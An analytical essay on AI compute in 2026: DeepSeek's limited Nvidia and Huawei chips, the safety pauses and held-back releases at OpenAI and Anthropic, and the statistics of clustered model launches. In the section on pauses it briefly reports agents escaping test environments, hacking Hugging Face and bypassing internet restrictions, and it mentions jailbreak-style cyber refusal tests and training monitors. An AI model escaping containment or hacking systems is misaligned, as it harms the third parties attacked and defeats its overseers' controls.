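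It is less clear which chips trained V4. Hours after the release, Huawei said V4-Flash was partly trained on its chips, Baptista reported for Reuters. Quartz (2026) noted that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown. Huawei's chips may have been used for post-training, which is closer to inference than pre-training is. Tom's Hardware describes a separate Huawei-led project that post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Cunningham found no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend chips, and thought the company still reserved Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

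### What Liang told investors

The most detailed account of DeepSeek's chip shortage is a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is authentic, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that firms that invested in DeepSeek did confirm it. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) warns that speech recognition software produced the text, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

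Liang said DeepSeek had about 20,000 H-class Nvidia chips or the equivalent, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). He thought DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the compute. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in December 2025 was about 85 times Liang's figure for DeepSeek, so his comparison may have been with a smaller competitor or only of the compute used for training.

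Liang also said that training a model as large as the world's largest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 Ascend 950s, not counting any chips used for research. DeepSeek's allocation from Huawei was about 16,000 chips. Liang was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to blame the gap on a lack of resources. But he also told the investors that 50 billion yuan wouldn't be enough to train such a model.

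### Why switching chips takes time

Developers have spent years writing and tuning their software for Nvidia chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. To move a model to these chips, programmers have to rewrite the low-level routines that do most of the calculation, then check that the results still agree. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek published Ascend versions of many of its routines on September 30, 2026, five months after the V4 preview. Liang expected the next such move to be easier because AI can now write much of this code.

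The chips also differ in the arithmetic they support. DeepSeek trains in an 8-bit floating-point format that the Ascend 950 can use directly but Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, can't. That limitation may be one reason the 2025 attempt failed, although nobody has confirmed it.

Communication between chips is harder too. DeepSeek's models consist of many specialized parts, called experts, spread across different chips. The chips exchange data constantly because the model has to send each token to the few experts that process it. Because each Ascend chip is weaker, Huawei has to link more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, while an Nvidia rack connects 72. One slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others, and after a failure the run has to restart from its last saved point. Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress only 40–75% of the time.

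Chip failures disrupt inference less than training, because each failure affects only the users on one small group of chips. Inference also depends more on memory speed, where Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training. DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would therefore match about 5,000 GB300s for inference, but only 1,600 to 2,000 for training.

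These differences can add months to a model's schedule. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in about 49 days. The same number of GB300s would need about five. With only 16,000 Ascend chips, the run would take:

**49 × 50,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 153 days**

That would leave no Huawei chips for users or experiments in the meantime.

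Pre-training on Chinese chips is possible, however. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them without having to return to an earlier checkpoint. Cunningham finds the claim plausible and estimates the run used about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times V3's compute. LongCat still performs well below the leading models.

### What the Ascend 950 now does

DeepSeek says that its Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures that DeepSeek disclosed on December 1 for a two-hour period. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, half of the answers started within 277 milliseconds, and each user received about 138 tokens per second. Those responses are fast for such long requests, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the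 input from earlier requests. DeepSeek hasn't said what share of its traffic runs on Huawei chips. In 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that most of it still ran on Western hardware.

*国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that each Ascend card generates 117.9 yuan an hour in revenue running V4.1 Flash, against 318.1 yuan on an unnamed comparison platform. At the same prices, lower revenue means the Ascend card produces fewer tokens, though the article presents the difference as a cost advantage. The ratio of 2.7 is close to Cunningham's estimate for the GB300, so the other platform may well use a recent Nvidia chip.

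Analysts cited in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) expect inference to move to Huawei's Ascend chips, which would free Nvidia chips for training. The Ascend chips could then speed up the development of DeepSeek's next model even if DeepSeek uses none of them for pre-training.

### Horinger

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates how little compute China has. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that its working capacity was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate was about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. They estimated the buildings' power from the cooling equipment in satellite images, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. Two weeks later, Epoch raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers Horinger's share to about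 5.5%.

Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, and there is no evidence that DeepSeek trains there. But Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

Slow construction doesn't explain the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, 20 months later. New Carlisle and Abilene each took 16 months, but New Carlisle opened with 300,000 H100-equivalents and Abilene with 127,000, while Horinger opened with 19,000. Horinger's chips are also less efficient, providing about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,230 at Abilene. With Abilene's chips, Horinger's current power supply would support roughly 210,000 H100-equivalents.

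*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has over 24 gigawatts of data centers and can add 100 megawatts in 12 months. Chips are much scarcer. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is fast memory. Huawei has relied partly on a foreign stockpile that Epoch expects to run out this year, and Chinese suppliers are only beginning to produce fast memory in volume. In September, Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

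DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data center in Inner Mongolia, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). This is a weak source for such a large claim. If the claim is true, DeepSeek needs half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the chips could easily arrive after the building is finished.

### Why the lag is so short

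In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. This comparison uses whichever open model is best at the time, so DeepSeek's own lag may be longer. V3.2 scored 145 in December 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI released o3, which scored 147. Chinese models as a group trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025. Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months is longer, perhaps because he was judging more than benchmark scores.

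All of these lags are short for a developer with so little compute. If the leaders' compute triples every year, they had a twentieth of today's amount:

**log(20) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.7 years ago**

DeepSeek must therefore be making up for the missing chips in some other way.

Efficient research partly explains DeepSeek's short lag behind American developers. The March 2025 version of V3 scored about the same as Grok 3, which xAI had released five weeks earlier and trained with roughly 100 times as much compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model trained with slightly more compute than R1, matched R1's score but came out six and a half months later. DeepSeek also designed V4 to need less compute and memory for long texts, a saving that doesn't depend on anyone else's model. Liang told investors that research on reasoning takes few chips and mostly needs ideas. But American developers can read DeepSeek's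 papers and use the same methods with far more chips, so efficiency alone probably wouldn't keep the lag this short for long.

DeepSeek could also have learned from models that others had already released. OpenAI had released reasoning models before R1, so DeepSeek knew the approach was worth its limited compute. A more direct way to learn from other models is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Parekh lists three American resources that Chinese developers have used: the outputs of American models, smuggled Nvidia chips, and Nvidia chips rented abroad. That commentary covers the whole industry and doesn't show how much DeepSeek relied on any of them. Low training compute can't show whether DeepSeek used distillation, because distillation would also let a small training run produce a strong model.

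DeepSeek's release dates don't show how much restricted chip supply affected its progress either. A four-month lag could result from better methods, distillation or more Nvidia chips than DeepSeek admits to having. The failed Huawei run may have used up much of the 16 months between V3 and V4, but DeepSeek may also have had too few Nvidia chips for a larger model, or have preferred to keep improving V3 while it was still getting better. Distinguishing between these explanations would require dated records of DeepSeek's training runs and the chips it used, which it hasn't published.

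In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies moved to cut off all three of Parekh's resources at once. If the lag grows in 2027, at least one of those resources probably mattered, but it will be hard to tell which.

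## Models held back after the compute was ready

DeepSeek lacked the chips to train the models it wanted. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had enough chips but still stopped some training and kept some models from the public because of safety and security concerns or a government order. Pausing training delays the model's completion. Delaying release keeps a trained model inside the company, while a limited release lets only some people outside the company use it.

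| Dates | Developer | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr to Jun 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Limited release of Mythos Preview, until the general release of Fable 5 | About two months |
| Jun 12 to Jul 1 | Anthropic | Shutdown of Fable 5 after a government order | 19 days |
| Between Jul and mid-Aug | OpenAI | Pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| Around Aug | Anthropic | Pause in training unreleased models | Several weeks |
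| Aug 7 to Sep 3 | OpenAI | Delay before Astra's release | At most 27 days |
| Sep 3 to Sep 8 | OpenAI | Limited release of Astra | Five days |
| From late Sep | OpenAI | Second pause in training | 11 days |
| Nov 2026 to Jan 2027 | Anthropic | Postponement of the next pre-training run | At least six weeks |

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence gave this concern some support. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but the gain in finding them was unclear.

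On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. An Anthropic product executive said at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The public never got Mythos Preview itself, so the two months in the table are the gap between two different models.

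The wait may have begun earlier. SemiAnalysis has claimed that an Anthropic model had been awaiting release since February. If that model was Mythos, its limited release came after about two months and the public release of Fable 5 after about four. The claim is unconfirmed, and even if it is right, the model may have spent much of that time in post-training or safety tests. April is therefore the earliest firm date for the start of the wait.

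### Astra from August 7 to September 8

OpenAI documented its hold on Astra in three posts. The first, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announced on August 7 that the company couldn't rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that links dangerous capabilities to required protections. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point.

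Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run yet, in Abilene, and the hold on its release began because the model proved so capable. A weaker Astra trained on a smaller cluster might have come out sooner.

A separate incident had already interrupted some of Astra's training, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In July, other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described this pause in the past tense on August 18, so it must have begun by August 4.

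OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, six days before Astra launched. The longer hold probably delayed Astra's successors rather than Astra itself, because OpenAI describes the runs it held back longest as work on future versions of Astra, and six days would hardly be enough to train, test and release a model of this kind.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now strong enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also added monitoring that could stop the model in the middle of a task.

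The limited release of Astra followed on September 3. On September 8, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that any customer of Amazon's model service could use it. That is the first firm date for general availability, although OpenAI was also due to open Astra to paying ChatGPT users and API customers around then. Even then, OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to approved users.

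OpenAI hasn't published Astra's original target release date, so the exact delay is uncertain. The August 7 finding can't have delayed the release by more than 27 days, and the earlier pause probably added no more than two weeks. Astra was therefore up to about six weeks late, or less if the two periods overlapped. GPT-4 spent longer than that in safety work and post-training, with much less publicity.

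One of the new safeguards permanently increases the compute needed for training. OpenAI now runs automated monitors on all reinforcement learning that uses tools, at least for its stronger models, and estimates that they add roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. On a fixed number of chips, a 60-day run made up entirely of monitored inference would take 72 days. A new data center can therefore do somewhat less training than it could without the monitors.

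### Two more pauses

On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The 11-day pause was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*. OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether pre-training, which doesn't involve tools, stopped too. Astra was already on general release, so any delay affected later models.

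Anthropic's own pause is harder to date. At the start of September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. But in mid-August, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The pause had probably begun by then, perhaps for other models. Anthropic's public statements at the time didn't reveal it, and it can't be tied to a particular release.

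Written policies were not much of a guide to when a company would pause either. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it still paused within about six months. It had dropped the commitment because it thought pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

### Anthropic's next pre-training run

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced a longer hold on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers need to slow down, but that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He disclosed that Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model in November but had postponed this until January, a delay of six weeks or more. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the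 company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then.

If the delay is exactly six weeks, the run was due to start between November 20 and 30 and will now start between January 1 and 11. In that case, most of the delay was still to come when Amodei announced it, so it is partly a promise, and nobody can yet check whether Anthropic will keep it.

Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference to projects that include alignment work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The delay would have been a much weaker step if those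 employees had spent the six weeks improving the training recipe.

OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, one of the last stages before release, so it could delay a model that was weeks from launch. Anthropic's postponement affects a model that is many months away, and its existing models remain on sale.

Could new chips make up the lost time? For a run that would have taken 90 days, a developer that starts 42 days late has 48 days left to finish on the original date. Its cluster would have to be faster by a factor of:

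**90 ÷ (90 − 42) ≈ 1.9**

Anthropic's next Google TPUs start arriving in 2027, but nothing suggests that they will nearly double its largest training cluster by early January. The model will probably be late by most of the six weeks, unless Anthropic shortens a later stage.

### What the government asked for

The clearest government intervention came on June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order applied to foreign nationals living in the United States and even to those working for Anthropic (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Anthropic cut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

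Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* credits the end of the standoff to a single safety filter, which blocked a technique that Amazon researchers had flagged. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls this a fragile truce. The chips that served Fable 5 had been available throughout the standoff.

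Review before release is voluntary. In early August the Trump administration briefed selected companies on a framework for evaluating new models, but it left open how long a review would take and what would count as a serious enough national risk. The details still weren't public when OpenAI disclosed its training pause on August 18.

OpenAI seems to have decided to delay Astra before telling the government. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", and there is no sign that the government asked for the delay. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies test the model. After what happened to Fable 5, a developer had good reason to involve officials early, because an order after the launch would be far more disruptive than a few weeks of testing before it.

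The same voluntary testing took place around the 13-day limited release of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but this doesn't show that the tests determined the date of general release.

### Other explanations

Anthropic was short of inference chips when it restricted Mythos Preview, and Mythos was larger and more expensive to run than its Opus models. Fable 5 came out about a month after Anthropic rented Colossus 1, roughly when one would expect if the company had been waiting for chips. The shortage may well have left Anthropic in less of a hurry. But a developer that only lacks chips can raise the price or cap usage, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. A shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic chose organizations that would use Mythos to secure software, or why it added safeguards to Fable 5.

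A compute shortage is a weak explanation for Astra's delay. OpenAI moved the model from limited release to general availability in only five days. It charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5 and far less than it had charged for GPT-4.5 during a GPU shortage. Holding back large training runs in August should also have freed some chips for users. Two more buildings in Abilene had started operating by September 10, and that timing is consistent with a shortage, but OpenAI attributes the delay to safeguards.

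Critics suspect companies, mainly Anthropic, of commercial motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company called for an industry slowdown on June 4, days after reportedly filing confidentially to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Anthropic still released Fable 5 on June 9. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead.

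That argument works better for the public appeals than for the November delay, which Anthropic decided on alone. By Amodei's account, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay helps competitors considerably. Anthropic had also completed its public offering before it announced the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors weren't obviously alarmed, though the stock had been trading for only 11 days and could have risen for many other reasons.

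However, the delay probably costs less than it seems to, because chips meant for pre-training can serve customers for six weeks, and Anthropic has been paying a premium for that kind of capacity. OpenAI's own two pauses had also just set some of its training back by 25 days.

A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the pause may be part of the normal training cycle, because Anthropic may have just finished pre-training one group of models and need its chips for post-training. Amodei's statement that the run had been due in November counts against this, but outsiders can't see the original schedule. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, and they may be able to settle the question.

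OpenAI's motives are easier to test because its pauses were inconvenient. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company was trying to regain the initiative at the time. Advertising does not explain the pauses well, because OpenAI could have promoted Astra as dangerously capable without stopping any training. Safety and security are the best explanation for the pauses at both companies and for most of the delay to Astra. A shortage of chips probably played some part in the restrictions on Mythos.

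### Using a model before releasing it

A developer can benefit from a new model as soon as it works well enough for staff to use. Staff can have it write code, run experiments, produce training data for smaller models or check another model's work. Serving a few thousand employees takes far fewer chips than serving the public, so a company can do this even when it is short of inference capacity.

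Astra had helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics before OpenAI launched it. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to ABC News, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Some of that help came from models the public could also use, so the estimate doesn't isolate the value of unreleased models.

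When a developer holds back a trained model, the public gets it later, but the developer can use it in the meantime to release the next model sooner. Outsiders who judge a company's progress only by its releases will underestimate what its new computing capacity has already produced.

Some of the restrictions in 2026 limited internal use too. In August OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, and a significant number of jobs were still on hold 11 days later. The June export order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

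*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also used the November essay to announce an experimental 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During those two weeks, the company won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Its researchers can keep working with the previous model, so they lose only the new model's improvements over it. The wait is also much shorter than the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. If Anthropic held back another model for two months, its researchers would have about six weeks to build on it before the public could use it.

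## Why releases cluster

OpenAI held Astra back for weeks, then launched it within three days of new models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The leading American developers now release models so often that their launches routinely coincide by chance, even without a common cause such as a new generation of chips or a race between rivals. In the year to August 2026, they launched models in the same week about as often as they would have if each had picked its dates at random.

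### Five apparent clusters

Five periods since 2023 look like clusters. The dates up to February 2026 come from Epoch AI, except for the first Claude, which isn't in its list of releases.

| Date | Release | New base model? | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | Yes | General |
| Mar 14, 2023 | Claude | Yes (Anthropic's first public model) | General |
| Aug 5, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Probably not | General |
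| Aug 5, 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Probably | General |
| Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | Unclear | General |
| Nov 13, 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Probably not | General |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Probably | General |
| Nov 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Unclear | General |
| Feb 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Unclear | General |
| Feb 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Probably not | General |
| Sep 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably not | General (Mythos 5.1 limited) |
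| Sep 2, 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | General |
| Sep 2, 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Probably not | General |
| Sep 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Probably | Limited |

Only the first cluster clearly includes new base models from two developers. The two February models look more like updates. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a model that combines the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning of GPT-5.2. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 is better at coding than its predecessor. Neither description rules out new pre-training.

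The September cluster consists mostly of updates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the model is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash and refers readers to the older model's documentation for training data and hardware. Meta's release was also an update, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 improves on the June release in coding and office work. Mythos 5.1 shouldn't count as a separate model, because AWS (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with its cybersecurity and biology abilities left in.

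Astra's place in the cluster depends on which release date is counted. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model reached Business customers and the more expensive Pro plans on September 4, a day after the limited release. Amazon's model service opened it to every customer the following week, on September 8.

### How many shared weeks to expect by chance

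Suppose four developers each release six models a year, in weeks picked at random. In any given week, each has a 6 in 52 chance of releasing something, or about 0.115, and a 0.885 chance of releasing nothing. The binomial formula gives the chance of each outcome:

**No releases: 0.885⁴ ≈ 0.612**

**Exactly one developer: 4 × 0.115 × 0.885³ ≈ 0.320**

**Two or more: 1 − 0.612 − 0.320 ≈ 0.068**

Over 52 weeks, that comes to about 3.5 weeks with at least two developers. The same method works for three or more:

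**4 × 0.115³ × 0.885 + 0.115⁴ ≈ 0.0056**

The chance of this happening at least once in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0056)⁵², or about one in four.

Real developers release more often than that. From August 14, 2025 to August 13, 2026, Epoch's list has 9 separate release dates for OpenAI, 10 for Anthropic, 9 for Google, 5 for xAI and 3 for Meta. Because the rates differ, each developer needs its own probability. The chance that none of the five releases anything in a given week is:

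**43/52 × 42/52 × 43/52 × 47/52 × 49/52 ≈ 0.470**

Adding the five developers' probabilities of being the only one to release something gives 0.388, which leaves 0.142 for two or more. The table compares the expected number of shared weeks with the actual number.

| Developers releasing in the same calendar week | Expected, four at 6 a year | Expected, five at observed rates | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
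| At least two | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7 |
| At least three | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2 |
| At least four | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0 |

The match is close. Two or more weeks with three developers would occur by chance in about 27% of years.

Developers also avoid Mondays and Fridays, which makes same-day launches more likely to occur by chance. Of the 36 releases, 31 came out on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. If each release kept its weekday but moved to a random week, there would be an average of 2.4 same-day pairs in a year, compared with the three that occurred.

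The timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases is slightly more suspicious. The two companies have launched models on the same day three times since March 2023, including the launch of the first Claude. We would expect about one shared date by chance, and three or more about 8% of the time. But there are ten possible pairs among five developers, and this one attracts attention because of its shared launch dates.

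Companies may still have timed some launches deliberately, despite the good match. The expected number of shared weeks varies by about 2.5 from year to year, so the total would have to reach 12 or 13 to stand out. If one or two of the seven were deliberate, the total wouldn't reveal it. The list also leaves out limited releases such as Mythos Preview, and some of its dates are debatable. For example, it puts Grok 3 in April 2025, seven weeks after xAI launched it.

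The cluster of releases in September 2026 is harder to explain by chance. At the previous year's rates, four of the five developers would release models in the same week about once in 15 years. At the faster pace of July and August, when the five made eight releases in two months, this would happen about once in four years. If Astra's release is dated September 8 instead, only three developers released models in the first week of September, which should happen about once a year.

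More frequent updates will produce more clusters even if developers don't change their strategy. If each of the four developers in the first example doubled its output to 12 releases a year, the expected number of weeks with releases from at least two developers would rise from 3.5 to 12, and weeks with releases from at least three would become seven times as common.

### Do new chips arrive at the same time?

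Several developers receive the same generation of chips within a few months of each other. NVIDIA says that OpenAI trained and deployed GPT-5.2 on infrastructure that included both Hopper and GB200 systems, but trained and served GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on GB200s. It also lists Cohere, Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab among the companies training on Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200. In one industry benchmark, GB200 systems trained the benchmark's largest model three times as fast as Hopper systems. A speedup like that could let many developers release better models in the same year.

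Getting similar hardware at about the same time is much less likely to make developers release models in the same week than in the same broad period. OpenAI's first building in Abilene and xAI's first cluster at Colossus 2 both used GB200s and began operating 23 days apart in autumn 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by the following April, while Epoch's list, which runs to mid-August 2026, does not include Grok 5. Software, post-training and safety work had caused the two schedules to diverge widely.

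Suppose two developers switch on identical clusters on the same day, and the time each takes to release a model varies with a standard deviation of two months. They would release within a week of each other only about 6% of the time.

The clusters don't fit this explanation well either. Nvidia's list of companies training on Blackwell doesn't include Anthropic, which uses three suppliers' chips and hasn't said which ones trained Opus 4.6. Google, which released an update in September, trains on its own TPUs, while OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia chips. A shared chip cycle could explain that week in September only if two different supply chains had delivered at the right times and three of the four developers had needed the new chips for an update.

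### Do rivals time their launches?

A developer can easily release a finished update a few days earlier or later, but it can't finish pre-training early to spoil a rival's launch. Strategic timing is therefore most plausible for updates, which make up these clusters.

There is little direct evidence of companies' motives for choosing particular release dates. In 2023 OpenAI asked forecasters how GPT-4's timing might affect competition, so it was clearly considering its rivals. But that concerned a delay of months and doesn't explain why GPT-4 launched on the same day as Claude. Epoch has inferred that competition left OpenAI too little time to build a larger GPT-5 for its August 2025 release, but this doesn't explain the choice of week. None of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic is known to have said that a rival's plans determined its November 2025 release date.

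OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*, calls the February launches "synchronized" but gives no evidence that either company knew the other's schedule. It reports that executives traded insults that week, which makes deliberate timing believable. OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for the date.

The September evidence is similar. Axios wrote that Meta was "trying to keep pace" with competitors that had made announcements that week, but that was the reporter's interpretation. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that Meta's update would help with future products such as personal agents. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. That gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, but it couldn't release Astra until the model's safeguards were ready.

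Competition has affected access and price more clearly than release dates. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only at API prices because it was worried about computing capacity. It then announced that the model would stay in the more expensive plans from July 20, 11 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that competition from Sol had made the original plan untenable. This is an outsider's inference, but it fits the timing. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free enough chips. A rival's launch can affect how a developer divides its compute even when it doesn't change a release date.

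### Conferences, advertising and holidays

Google's annual developer conference sets the clearest deadline. Google released Gemini models around the event on May 14, 2024, May 20, 2025 and May 19, 2026. Because it announces the conference months ahead, rivals know when to expect news. OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before the 2024 launch, and Anthropic released Claude 4 two days after the 2025 one.

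Two matches in three years are weak evidence that the timing was deliberate, though it looks that way and may have been. At recent rates, at least one of the four other developers would launch something in 43% of weeks. None of the five clusters falls in May.

The February 5 launches came three days before the Super Bowl, during which OpenAI and Anthropic were due to show competing advertisements. Releasing a new model just before a very expensive advertisement makes commercial sense, but the evidence that the game influenced the timing is circumstantial, since OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention it. There is even less reason to think that earnings reports or stock market listings set the dates of the five clusters.

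Year-end holidays seem to matter more. In each of the last three winters, Epoch's list has no releases from the five developers for 35 to 50 days starting in mid-December. The longest gap ended on February 5, 2026, and three of the year's seven shared weeks fell in the next five weeks. This is the best evidence in the data that releases cluster after a common pause, although nobody predicted the pattern in advance and a few of those releases might have come out in February anyway.

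### Did the September delays end together?

A shared safety concern could make releases cluster by delaying several developers at once. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had held models back, and the White House was planning to vet the most advanced ones before release. On August 19, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and can't overtake. Two weeks later, four developers launched models.

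The explanation fits Astra, which OpenAI had delayed for safeguards. It might also fit Fable 5.1, since Anthropic had paused some training during the summer, but that pause involved unreleased models and nobody has connected it to Fable 5.1. The explanation doesn't fit the Meta and Google releases. Wang told Axios that Meta had "not yet had to pause", and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after its predecessor, so a long delay seems unlikely.

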